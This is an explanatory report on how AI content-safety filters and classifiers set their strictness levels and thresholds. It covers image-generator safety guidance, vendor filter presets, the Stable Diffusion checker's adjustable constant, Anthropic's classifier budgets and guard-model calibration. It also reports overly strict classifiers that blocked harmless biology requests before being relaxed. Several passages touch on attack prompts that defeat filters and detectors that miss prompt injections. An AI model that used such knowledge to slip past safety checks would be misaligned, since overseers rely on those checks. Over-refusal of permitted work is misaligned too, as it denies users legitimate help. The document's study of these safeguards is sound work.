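Zero is certainly too low, since Yu and Moon show images that are still unsafe at Max. Classifiers also miss unsafe images. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports a test of Safe Latent Diffusion on prompts from seven categories of harm, in which the Q16-based measure rated 17.0% of images inappropriate and human annotators judged 18.3% unsafe. Wrong flags and misses may have roughly cancelled out in that test. The gap was larger on a set of disguised nudity prompts, where Safe Latent Diffusion was combined with another safeguard. NudeNet flagged 29.7% of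 those images, while annotators judged 44.1% unsafe. A difference of one or two percentage points between presets is small compared with errors of that size.

### What the quality scores miss

FID doesn't measure how well images match their prompts. If someone asks for three blue vases and gets two red ones, the statistics of the whole collection barely change. Researchers therefore usually add a CLIP score, which uses a network trained on captioned images to measure how well an image fits its prompt overall. In both studies of the four presets, this score got only slightly worse as guidance got stronger.

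Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that neither measure is good enough. They show pictures with the wrong number or colour of vases that get a higher CLIP score than the correct picture. They prefer TIFA, a test that turns each prompt into questions about the picture. For "three golden retrievers", the questions might be whether the picture shows dogs, what breed they are and how many there are. The test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. They generated one image per prompt and used an AI model that can interpret images to answer the questions. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

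Their clearest example is DES, a method that retrains the text encoder, the part of the system that turns a prompt into numbers. These are some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | TIFA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
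| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES improved the model's FID but lowered its TIFA score, which means the model got more details wrong. The drop was especially large for food, from 84.1 to 71.1. The CLIP score did not reflect this, because it was about the same for food as for categories whose TIFA scores fell much less.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. After the retraining, the numbers that represent different harmless prompts have only 80% of their original spread, and some prompts have new nearest neighbours. The system then has more trouble telling similar requests apart. Categories whose prompts were squeezed together more also lost more detail, but this is only a correlation. To test the idea, the researchers added two penalties to the training of DES, one against squeezing the prompts together and one against reshuffling their neighbours. The resulting method,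 SAGE, recovered most of the lost detail and protected almost as well as DES. On average, 1.2% of harmful prompts still produced an unsafe image, compared with 1.0% for DES.

The explanation doesn't apply to Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the text encoder unchanged, but the warning about FID does. The Medium preset looks far worse than DES by FID, yet it keeps more of what the user asked for by TIFA. FID can therefore exaggerate a loss as well as hide one, so the figures calculated above may overstate or understate the loss users would notice.

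Medium's losses are also uneven. It scored almost as well as the unguided model on drawing the right number of things (63.0 against 63.6), but worse on activities (63.2 against 68.2) and shapes (52.2 against 58.0). On GenEval, a second test with 553 simple prompts, it drew single objects nearly as well as the unguided model. When the prompt named two objects, such as a cat and a bicycle, it drew both correctly 25.8% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the unguided model, a drop of about a quarter.

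In return, Medium gave only modest protection in these tests. Across five sets of harmful prompts, four of them designed as attacks, it reduced the average share of prompts that produced unsafe images from 67.6% to 59.8%. Yousaf and colleagues have their own method to promote. They also tested only Medium, so their results don't show how much detail Strong and Max lose. A TIFA score for all four levels would be more useful to someone choosing a preset than another FID score.

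### What adaptive methods gain

If a fixed preset changes harmless pictures too much and harmful ones too little, methods that adapt to each picture should provide more safety for the same loss of quality. The results mostly support this, though there are some doubts about how researchers measured quality.

Xiang and colleagues started from Max and steered away from only the most relevant category of harm at each step. Flagged images on I2P fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. The flagged share fell by 61% for sexual prompts, but by only 1% for harassment. On 1,000 harmless captions, FID went from 52.11 to 52.00 and the CLIP score from 29.22 to 29.36, so the extra safety caused no measurable loss of quality. However, the adaptive version recovers very little of the CLIP score already lost under Max, since the unguided model scored 31.43.

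*Decoupled Safety Control* adds a further correction to Safe Latent Diffusion only when the evidence supports it. FID improved from 36.47 to 32.68, while the CLIP score fell from 29.28 to 28.65, so the pictures may look more like photographs but match their captions less well. A TIFA test is worthwhile when quality measures disagree like this. On prompts from seven categories of harm, the share of inappropriate images fell from 17.0% to 13.1%, or from 18.3% to 11.9% by human annotators' ratings.

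*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts the finished picture at each step of generation and has a detector score the prediction for safety. If the score is bad enough, the system slightly changes the numbers that represent the prompt, in the direction that would improve the score. A developer can adjust how large these changes are, how often they happen and how bad the score must be to trigger them.

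Na and colleagues measured this trade-off on newer models with three increasingly strict triggers. On violent prompts, the share of FLUX images that GPT-4o judged safe rose from 11% without the safeguard to 28%, 53% and then 70%. FID on harmless captions stayed at about 56.5 for the first two settings and rose to 57.8 at the third, where the CLIP score also fell noticeably. Results for Stable Diffusion 3 were similar. As with the original presets, the strictest setting reduced image quality the most, but here the earlier settings barely reduced it.

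The method is slow and uses a lot of memory. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a batch of four pictures took between 24 and 51 seconds, depending on the settings, and 45 gigabytes of graphics memory. The unguided model needed 16 seconds and 8 gigabytes, and Safe Latent Diffusion needed 23 seconds and 13.5 gigabytes. Using less precise arithmetic halved the new method's memory use and made it considerably faster, with little effect on safety.

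On harmless captions, Na and colleagues' method had a better FID than the unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4 (22.00 against 23.22) and a slightly lower CLIP score (31.14 against 31.96). DES also had a better FID and a lower CLIP score in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, yet it had lost a good deal of detail. Both methods change how the system represents the prompt, but Na and colleagues' method does so only while a picture is forming and leaves the encoder intact. It may well preserve detail better for that reason, but a good FID isn't enough to show this.

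## How filter presets turn scores into levels

Most vendors' filters apply a preset in the same way. The filter scores a text or image for each category of harm, such as hate speech or violence. The vendor divides the range of possible scores into bands, such as negligible, low, medium and high, and the developer's chosen level determines which bands the filter blocks. If the score in any category falls in a blocked band, the filter stops the whole text or image.

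Vendors' scores measure different things. Amazon's filter estimates how likely content is to be harmful, Microsoft's rates how severe the harm would be, and Google's can take both into account. The same content can therefore pass one vendor's medium level and fail another's.

### One reply in Gemini's filter

Google's documentation for Gemini on Google Cloud (copy of July 2026) shows the scores of a reply that the filter blocked. The filter gave the reply two scores in each of four categories, one for probability and one for severity. It then sorted every score into one of four bands:

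| Category | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.954 (high) | 0.434 (medium) |
| Hate speech | 0.110 (negligible) | 0.285 (low) |
| Harassment | 0.111 (negligible) | 0.190 (negligible) |
| Sexually explicit | 0.229 (negligible) | 0.091 (negligible) |

The reply was very likely to be dangerous content, which Google defines as content that promotes harmful goods, services or activities or helps people get them. Its severity rating was only medium. Content can also have a low probability and a high severity. In the guide to the separate Gemini API (copy of October 2026), Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability score, but a reader might consider the second more severe.

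Whether the reply in the table is blocked depends on the level the developer sets and on a second setting, the blocking method. The severity method uses both the probability and severity scores, while the probability method ignores severity. As of July 2026, the severity method is the default on Google Cloud. Models older than Gemini 1.5 are an exception and default to the probability method, according to Google's June 2026 copy of the same page.

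With the probability method, all three blocking levels stop the reply because its probability score is high. The result with the severity method is less clear. Google's rule for the most lenient blocking level is to block "when the probability score or the severity score is HIGH". Read literally, this stops the reply too, because one high score is enough. But Google uses the same sentence for both methods, and "uses both" could also mean that both scores have to reach the level. In that case the reply passes, because its severity score is only medium.

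| Level | Probability method | Severity method, if one score is enough | Severity method, if both scores must reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | passes | passes | passes |
| Block few | blocked | blocked | passes |
| Block some | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Block most | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The literal reading seems more natural. It would also give the severity method a clear use in catching replies that are probably harmless but would do serious damage if they weren't. The sample doesn't show which reading is right, because Google doesn't say which level or method produced it. The hate speech scores are a small clue. On the literal reading, Block most with the severity method would also have blocked the reply for hate speech, because a severity of 0.285 counts as low, but Google's output marks only dangerous content as blocked. So the sample used a more lenient level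 or the probability method, or the literal reading is wrong.

Developers can easily run into this difference. Google Cloud's console, the website where they try out prompts and settings, uses only probability scores, as does the separate Gemini API. If a developer tests Block few in the console and then sets the equivalent level in an app's code without choosing a method, the app uses the severity method and may produce different results.

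Google's documentation doesn't give the scores that separate the bands, but its samples narrow them down a little. In the table above, a severity of 0.285 is low, while Google labels the rude reply about the stubbed toe medium at 0.308. If the same cut points apply to both samples, medium severity begins between those two numbers, well below the 0.5 that four equal bands would give. The low band must also be narrow, because 0.190 still counts as negligible. Google describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, yet 0.285 and 0.308 both round to 0.3 and fall in different bands, so the filter presumably sorts the unrounded numbers. The probability scores in the samples are too far apart to narrow down the probability cut points much.

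### Severity on Azure, confidence on Bedrock

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rates only severity. Its text classifier gives each category a whole number from 0 to 7 based on how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. Microsoft's guide to the harm categories (November 2025) defines each number and gives an example. In the violence category, a product review of toy water guns for toddlers gets 0, and a sentence about lions and tigers killing one another gets 1. "Some people just need to be slapped" gets 3. A statement that victims of abuse deserve it gets 4, and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives gets 7.

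Azure then groups the numbers in pairs. Microsoft calls the four groups safe, low, medium and high in its guide (copy of June 2026) to severity levels in Foundry, the Azure service for building AI applications. Judging by the examples the two guides share, safe covers 0 and 1, low covers 2 and 3, medium covers 4 and 5, and high covers 6 and 7. A filter set to low blocks everything from 2 up, medium blocks from 4 up, and high blocks from 6 up. Safe content always passes. The sentence about slapping therefore passes at medium and high, and the one about lions passes at every setting.

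Pairing the numbers makes the levels simpler but coarser. Approval of abuse (4) and direct instructions for harming someone (5) fall into the same group, so no Foundry level blocks the instructions but allows the approval. A developer who calls the underlying text classifier directly can get the full scale from 0 to 7 and block only scores of 5 and above. This isn't possible for images without text, because the image classifier returns only 0, 2, 4 or 6.

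A level may also work differently across languages. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Portuguese, and warns that their accuracy and how often they wrongly block content may vary in others.

Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models from several companies, sorts content by confidence instead. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how the filter puts every prompt and reply into one of four bands (none, low, medium or high) in each of six categories. High confidence means the content is very likely to be harmful. The developer then chooses a filter strength. Low strength blocks only the high-confidence band, medium also blocks the medium band, and high also blocks the low band. "Low" is therefore the most lenient blocking level on Bedrock but the strictest on Azure.

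AWS gives the example of a statement with high confidence for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content. If the developer sets every filter to low strength, the hate score alone is enough to block the statement. If the developer turns the hate filter off and leaves the others at low, the statement passes. Raising the violence filter to medium then blocks it.

AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* shows that the output gives developers the band but no number, so they can't set a finer threshold as they could with Gemini's scores. Images go through the same four levels, but according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, customers have to turn on image filtering themselves.

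Confidence and severity can lead to opposite decisions. "Some people just need to be slapped" is plainly about violence, so a filter that scores confidence might put it in the high band and block it even at its most lenient level. Azure, which scores severity, blocks it only at the strictest level. A vaguely worded bomb threat might get a low confidence score and pass a filter set to block medium confidence and above, while a severity filter that recognised the threat would put it near the top of the scale. Neither kind of score is better for every purpose. A children's site may want to block even mild violence, while a crime writer's tool may only need to block the most severe.

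### Where a filter checks

On Azure, developers can set different levels for prompts and replies in each category, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters* (copy of December 2025). A counselling service could let people write openly about self-harm while filtering the model's replies more strictly. When either check blocks something, the developer gets an error that names the category, as Microsoft's page on default safety policies explains.

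Filters have more to check when they cover AI agents, which use tools such as search engines or databases to carry out tasks. As of June 2026, Microsoft's overview of guardrails lists two extra checkpoints for agents, both in preview. One checks what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool sends back.

An agent normally uses the filter settings of the model it runs on, but any settings the developer gives the agent replace the model's completely. In an example from Microsoft, the model's violence filter is set to high, while the agent's is set to low with no checks on tools. The filter then screens the agent's requests and final answers at the low setting, and nothing scans the tool traffic for violence. A developer who looked only at the model's settings would be wrong about what the filter blocks.

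### Image services that show only a level

Some companies publish their image generators' filter levels but not the scores behind them. OpenAI's *Create image*, a reference page for developers (copy of November 2026), lists two settings for its GPT Image models: "auto", the default, and "low", which filters less. The list has no off setting and nothing stricter than auto. The page doesn't explain whether low uses a higher threshold, covers fewer categories or both. OpenAI's separate moderation service gives developers more detail, with a score for each category.

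Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [flex]* describes a safety_tolerance setting for the company's image generator that runs from 0, the strictest, to 5, the most lenient. Anyone who wants to go above 5 has to contact the company. The same number controls both the check on the request and the check on the finished picture, so developers can't set them separately.

The error shows which check stopped the request. According to Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (June 2026), "Request Moderated" refers to the user's text or uploaded image, and "Content Moderated" refers to the result. The company advises customers to try a higher number if the filter flags content that is appropriate for their use.

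The scale was longer for FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs' *Image Editing* now calls a previous-generation model. The web-hosting company Vercel describes that model's range as 0 to 6. Neither scale has published scores behind it, so a developer who switches to FLUX.2 can't assume that a 4 still allows the same things. Black Forest Labs may have removed the most lenient level and kept the rest, or it may have moved every threshold.

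This table sets the main scales side by side:

| Product and date of page | What the filter scores | Levels | What each level blocks | Are the cut points public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Cloud, July 2026 | Probability, or probability and severity | Off and three blocking levels | Few: high; some: medium and up; most: low and up | No |
| Gemini API, October 2026 | Probability | Off and three blocking levels | Same as above, by probability only | No |
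| Azure Foundry, June 2026 | Severity, 0 to 7 | Three blocking levels; off needs approval | High: 6 and up; medium: 4 and up; low: 2 and up | Yes, with a definition in words for each number |
| Amazon Bedrock, undated | Confidence | None and three blocking levels | Low: high confidence; medium: medium and up; high: low and up | No |
| OpenAI GPT Image, November 2026 | Not stated | Two | Low blocks less than auto | No |
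| FLUX.2 [flex], undated | Not stated | Six, 0 to 5 | 0 blocks the most, 5 the least | No |

Azure publishes its cut points, which is helpful. A developer can look up what a score of 4 should look like, but not how often the classifier gives a 3 to content that deserves a 4. For the other products, developers have to test a level to find out what it blocks.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

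Stable Diffusion's safety checker has no named levels, but its code is public, so anyone can follow the whole calculation. The checker first uses a neural network called CLIP to turn the finished picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. CLIP gives a picture and a description that fits it similar embeddings, so the checker can compare the picture with descriptions of unwanted content.

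The checker stores embeddings for 17 unwanted concepts and computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each of them. Every concept has its own threshold. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, quotes the code, which amounts to this:

concept score = similarity − the concept's threshold + adjustment

If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the user gets a black image. The adjustment is a single constant, set to zero in the released code. According to a comment next to it, which also appears in a copy on Hugging Face, a higher value makes the filter stronger "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images", a trade-off vendors seldom state so plainly next to a setting.

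Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture's similarity to it is 0.195. The score is −0.005 and the picture passes. With an adjustment of 0.01, the score becomes 0.005 and the checker blocks the picture. The adjustment shifts all 17 thresholds by the same amount, so a developer who wants to be stricter about only one concept has to change that concept's threshold. A vendor could give the checker graded presets by naming three or four values of the adjustment.

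The checker already changes the constant itself in one case. Before checking a picture against the 17 concepts, it compares the picture with three "special care" concepts that its developers considered particularly sensitive. If the picture is too close to any of them, the code sets the constant to 0.01, which makes the check against the 17 concepts stricter for that picture. This replaces the old value instead of adding to it, so a developer who has raised the constant to, say, 0.03 would get a weaker check on these sensitive pictures than on others, and should change that line too.

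*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the checker was undocumented and covered only sexual content, not violence or gore. The lack of documentation also affects people with harmless requests. Boykis got a black square instead of a picture of dolphins and couldn't tell which concept had caused it, because the release contains only the concepts' embeddings, not the words they were made from.

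### What no level changes

Some safeguards work the same way at every level, such as Google's block on content that endangers children. On Google Cloud, as of July 2026, a second fixed filter stops replies that contain sensitive personal information. Each kind of block has its own code in the output, so a developer can see when changing the level wouldn't have helped. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes another check, for child sexual abuse images in requests to any of the Claude models that Google hosts. This check runs separately from the filters that Anthropic, Claude's maker, supplies with the models.

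Amazon has a similar check that is separate from Bedrock's filter strengths. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (copy of November 2026), the service looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers send or generate. It may block the request, and AWS may review the image and report it to the authorities. AWS also monitors some models for abuse after requests have been processed. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and its staff may review what the automated systems flag. A request that passes the filter at the chosen strength can therefore still be flagged later.

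Vendors also limit how lenient customers can make their filters. As of December 2025, any Azure customer could choose among the three blocking levels, but turning a filter off, or setting it to label content without blocking it, needed Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft wasn't accepting new ones. Some of Azure's other filters have no levels. The check for known text such as song lyrics, for instance, is either on or off.

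Developers also train models to decline some requests, and changing a filter level doesn't affect that training. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* treats Gemini's built-in safety and the fixed filters as the basic protection, and lists other tools that developers can add. Gemini may still refuse to answer a question when every adjustable filter is off.

When a model on Google Cloud refuses a request, the refusal is ordinary, completed text, so it should come with the normal completion code instead of the safety code. The developer can try rewording the request or changing the model's instructions, but a more lenient filter level won't help.

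## How a filter's cut points are chosen

The best threshold for a filter depends on how likely content with a given score is to be harmful and on how much worse it is to miss harmful content than to block harmless content. Companies could calculate the threshold directly if scores were accurate probabilities and everyone agreed on how bad each error is, but most filters' scores are overconfident and few companies can quantify the harm of a miss. Anthropic, which has published the most detail, instead decides how many harmless requests it is willing to block and sets the threshold to match.

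### The cost rule

Suppose a filter gives a request a calibrated score p, so that a share p of all requests with that score are harmful. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a harmful request through and C_wrong the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so it costs (1 − p) × C_wrong on average. Letting the request through costs p × C_miss on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

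p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Judgement about the costs | C_wrong : C_miss | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block | 1 : 9 | 0.1 |
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 1 : 1 | 0.5 |
| A wrong block is four times as bad as a miss | 4 : 1 | 0.8 |

A children's site might choose the first threshold and a crime writer's tool the last.

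The harm from a miss also depends on the content, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category. If a missed insult is as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for insults is 0.5. If missed bomb-making instructions are 99 times as bad as a wrong block, their threshold is 0.01. A severity score can give a rough idea of C_miss, while the probability score supplies p.

### One million requests

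Someone choosing between presets needs totals rather than the odds for a single request. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. These invented figures show what three levels would do:

| Level | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 950 (95%) | 19,980 (2%) | 5% |
| Medium | 800 (80%) | 2,997 (0.3%) | 21% |
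| Loose | 500 (50%) | 300 (0.03%) | 63% |

Moving from medium to strict catches 150 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 17,000 more harmless ones, or about 113 for each extra harmful request caught. Moving from loose to medium wrongly blocks only 9 more for each extra catch. Medium is therefore the best of the three if missing a harmful request is between 9 and about 113 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

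The rule that weighs misses against wrong blocks gives the same answer. The strict setting blocks 17,133 requests that medium lets through, and 150 of them, or 0.88%, are harmful. If a miss is 113 times as bad as a wrong block, the rule sets the threshold for blocking at a 1/114 probability that a request is harmful, which is also 0.88%.

The answer changes a great deal with the share of harmful requests, even if the filter stays the same:

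| Share of requests that are harmful | Wrong blocks per extra catch, loose to medium | Wrong blocks per extra catch, medium to strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,133 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 113 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1 |

The strict setting may suit a public chatbot that people constantly try to misuse, but on a company's internal writing tool it would block over a thousand harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught. A vendor therefore can't choose one default that suits both customers.

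Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses a similar calculation to compare language models as content moderators:

cost per item = (1 − π) × wrong-block rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is how many wrong blocks count as much as one miss. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 5% of content is harmful and both mistakes count equally, the weighted error per item is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, so OLMo is the better choice even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. If a miss counts ten times as much as a wrong block, the figures are 0.36 and 0.22, and Qwen is the better choice.

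### Budgets, catch rates and test scores

A developer who can't say how bad a miss is can still choose a threshold, for example by setting a limit on the share of harmless examples the filter may block. The developer runs the filter on harmless examples and lowers the threshold until it blocks that share. In the invented case, a limit of 0.3% selects medium. This choice still implies that a miss is as bad as somewhere between 9 and 113 wrong blocks, but the developer doesn't have to state a figure.

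A developer can instead set a minimum catch rate. If the filter has to catch 90% of harmful requests, only the strict setting qualifies, however many harmless requests it blocks. This makes sense when a single miss could be disastrous, but the developer needs a good collection of harmful examples to measure the rate.

A third approach is to pick the threshold with the highest combined accuracy score on a labelled test set. A common choice is F1, which is twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by the sum of all blocked items and all harmful items. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The trouble is that the winner depends on the test set:

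| Level | F1 on a test set that is half harmful | F1 on traffic that is 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Loose | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Safety test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful content than ordinary traffic. About half the items in Hu's test set are harmful, for example, so that a model can't score well by flagging everything. This mix is sensible for comparing models, but a threshold that maximises F1 on such a set will probably be much too strict in ordinary use.

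Setting a threshold to meet an error budget can also go wrong. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) had language models score emails for phishing and spam, and set thresholds meant to block 1% of legitimate emails. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the threshold blocked 4% of legitimate emails in the final test. The model had returned only 11 different scores, so large groups of emails shared a score, and any threshold had to block a whole group or none of it.

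The researchers then tried conformal calibration, which compares each new email with emails known to be harmless:

1. The filter scores 2,000 harmless emails.
2. For each new email, the system counts how many of the 2,000 scored at least as high.
3. It adds 1 to that count and divides by 2,001.
4. It blocks the email if the result is within the budget.

With a 1% limit on wrong blocks, the system blocks an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 harmless ones scored at least as high. This cut wrong blocks from 4% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o's scores, the catch rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use. The method keeps wrong blocks within the limit as long as new harmless emails resemble the 2,000, but it does not limit how much phishing and spam gets through.

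### Anthropic's published figures

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds for classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A prototype with thresholds that prioritized catching attacks refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, they tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers, one checking prompts and the other checking replies. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks within three limits:

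- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- at most 5% wrong blocks on single WildChat messages
- at most 5 percentage points more wrong blocks on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful

On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, this system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

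*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter budget of 0.1% of WildChat. One of its systems combines this budget with a required catch rate. A classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. It passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate classifier, whose threshold would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it worked alone. This fits the cost rule, because a wrong flag at the first stage only uses some computing time.

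The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a December 2025 shadow deployment, a trial in which classifiers score live requests without affecting the replies. That is 500 flags per million requests, compared with 440,000 refusals for the prototype and 3,800 extra refusals for the later 2025 version. These figures include requests that were correctly flagged or refused, so they don't measure how often each system was wrong to block a request.

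The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates the new design's improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older two-classifier design and gave it the 0.1% budget, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new threshold and changes in training may therefore account for most of the drop. A budget set on sample data also predicts refusals in real use only loosely. Three systems with thresholds based on a budget of 0.1% of WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic.

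For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models, meaning that its classifiers block more harmless and low-risk requests to be more certain of catching harmful ones. In August 2026 it changed course on biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% in the company's tests. A fallback inconveniences the user less than a refusal, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost rule, but evidently not one as low as Anthropic had first chosen.

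Users can find a safeguard unacceptable even when it affects little traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated a restriction on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company still apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible to users.

### Are the scores real probabilities?

The cost rule works only with calibrated scores. To check calibration, researchers group a model's predictions by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct. If the average confidence in a group is 95% and 80% of its predictions are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

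In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this error on twelve public benchmarks for nine guard models, which are language models trained to work as filters. WildGuard had the lowest average error for checking prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for checking replies, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% for both tasks. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor.

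Most of the models were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for example, made most of their predictions on one benchmark with more than 90% confidence. Models in the Llama Guard family mostly erred by missing harmful content. On that benchmark's prompts, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the harmless ones. High accuracy didn't ensure good calibration. On prompts designed to defeat safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

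Overconfidence matters most to a developer who wants a strict filter. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. One detector gave the attacks it missed an average score of only 0.0107. A developer who lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 to catch more attacks would still miss most of them.

### Repairing the scores

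Temperature scaling is the standard correction. It moves scores closer to 0.5 by an amount set by a single number, the temperature. At a temperature of 3, it takes the cube root of the odds. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, which become about 4.6 to 1, a score of 0.82. A score of 0.01 rises to 0.18, and 0.5 stays the same.

Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the filter is no better at telling harmful content from harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, it also makes the same decisions as before, which is why scaling recovered none of the missed attacks at that threshold in *From Detection to Decision*. But with a threshold of 0.1, a request that moves from 0.01 to 0.18 is now blocked, as is every harmless request with the same score. After scaling, a threshold from the cost rule corresponds more closely to the probability of harm it is meant to represent.

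Contextual calibration corrects a model's overall bias toward "safe" or "unsafe". The developer gives the model an input with no content, such as a single space, and divides the model's later probabilities by the ones it produced for that input. The method needs no labelled examples and, unlike temperature scaling, can change which label an input gets at a threshold of 0.5.

These are some of Liu and colleagues' results, as average calibration error in percent:

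| Guard model and task | No repair | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 2, replies | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, replies | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Contextual calibration slightly helped five of the six models that check prompts, but made most models worse at checking replies. It can also fail on prompts. WildGuard rated a single space 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 200, which raises a prompt's unsafe score from 1% to 67%. The correction cut WildGuard's error from 6.3% to 0.1% on a benchmark with only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a mostly harmless one.

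Temperature scaling was safer but weak, probably because the researchers chose each model's temperature on one benchmark and used it on all the others. When they instead chose it with 100 examples from the same source as the test, Llama Guard's error on those prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature from the other benchmark. Hu's later results are consistent with this. Hu fitted temperatures on half of the test items and checked them on the other half, and the calibration error of six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, which means they had been very overconfident.

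The problem persists in newer guard models. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error, 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence scores were less reliable. A well-calibrated model can still be a poor filter. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, but also the highest miss rate.

Even a perfectly calibrated score is accurate only for a particular mix of harmful and harmless content. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set that is half harmful. Content with that score is then nine times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. In traffic with 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, the odds that a request scoring 0.9 is harmful are 9 to 999, so only about 0.9% of such requests are harmful. To block requests with at least a 10% chance of being harmful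 in that traffic, a developer would need a threshold of about 0.99. *From Detection to Decision* also warns against applying its calibration curves to real traffic.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the service's scores as calibrated to reflect the probability that content violates a policy, but gives no calibration figures. Before applying the cost rule to these scores, a developer should test them on a labelled sample of the app's traffic.

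### Why a cut point drifts

A threshold that works today can stop working when the classifier is updated. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, to rescore about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A website that blocked everything above 0.5 would have become much more lenient, and its operators might not have known why, because the service didn't announce every update.

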